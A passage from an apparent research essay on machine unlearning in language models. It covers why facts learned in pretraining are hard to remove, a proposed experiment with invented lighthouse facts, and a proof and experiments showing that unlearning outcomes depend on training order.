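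Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If a model learned a fact in a late stage of training, restoring its weights from before that stage removes the fact completely and keeps everything the model knew then. No such earlier version exists for a fact learned in pretraining. Under their assumptions, forgetting that fact must harm some other knowledge, and the minimum harm grows faster than the amount of forgetting.

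To fix this, the facts about the lighthouses could be taught during pretraining. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* trains its models from scratch on invented biographies, and the same approach would work with a small model whose training text mixes the lighthouse facts with ordinary writing. Running the experiment once with facts taught during pretraining and once with facts taught afterwards would show whether the curves keep their shape. If they do, they are more likely to hold for large models too, where no one can count the routes to a fact. If redundancy affects only the facts taught during pretraining, tests on benchmarks such as TOFU would be a poor guide to how hard it is to remove hazardous knowledge.

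### When matching a retrained model is impossible

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove that some common methods can't reliably make a model behave like the never-taught model, one retrained without the forget set, because the outcome depends on the order in which the original model learned things.

The proof concerns a simple linear model trained on two datasets in turn. Training on A and then B gives slightly different weights from training on B and then A. Both versions then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If X holds the inputs of the k examples in the forget set, y the answers and η the size of each step, one step is

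new weights = weights + (2η/k) Xᵀ(X · weights − y)

Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y and leaves

difference after t steps = (I + M)ᵗ × initial difference, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Here I leaves a vector unchanged, and M adds to the difference along every direction in which the forget set has any extent. If M adds 10% at each step, an initial difference of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps. Two models this far apart can't both be close to a single retrained model, so a method that ignores the training history must fail for at least one of them.

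Language models showed the same dependence on order. Yu, He and colleagues trained five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in the same four stages, varying whether the stage they would later unlearn came first, second, third or last. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the stage being unlearned. An experimenter should therefore put other training between teaching the lighthouses and removing them.

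Training order can also affect how far forgetting spreads. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of the same kind of response, and the researchers then made it unlearn one. The other wording also faded under two of the six training orders, but remained under the other four. The number of routes a removal misses might also depend on when the model learned each one.

None of this rules out excess recovery as a measure. The measure uses the never-taught model to show what the cues reveal on their own, and doesn't require the unlearned model to match it in every answer. The proof also applies only to methods that use only the forget set, which excludes RMU and any other method with a retain loss. It assumes a single retrained model as the target, but an experimenter working with invented facts can train a separate never-taught model for each training order. The lighthouse experiment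 should include such a model for each of several orders. If excess recovery rises with the number of routes under some orders and stays flat under others, training order matters at least as much as redundancy.
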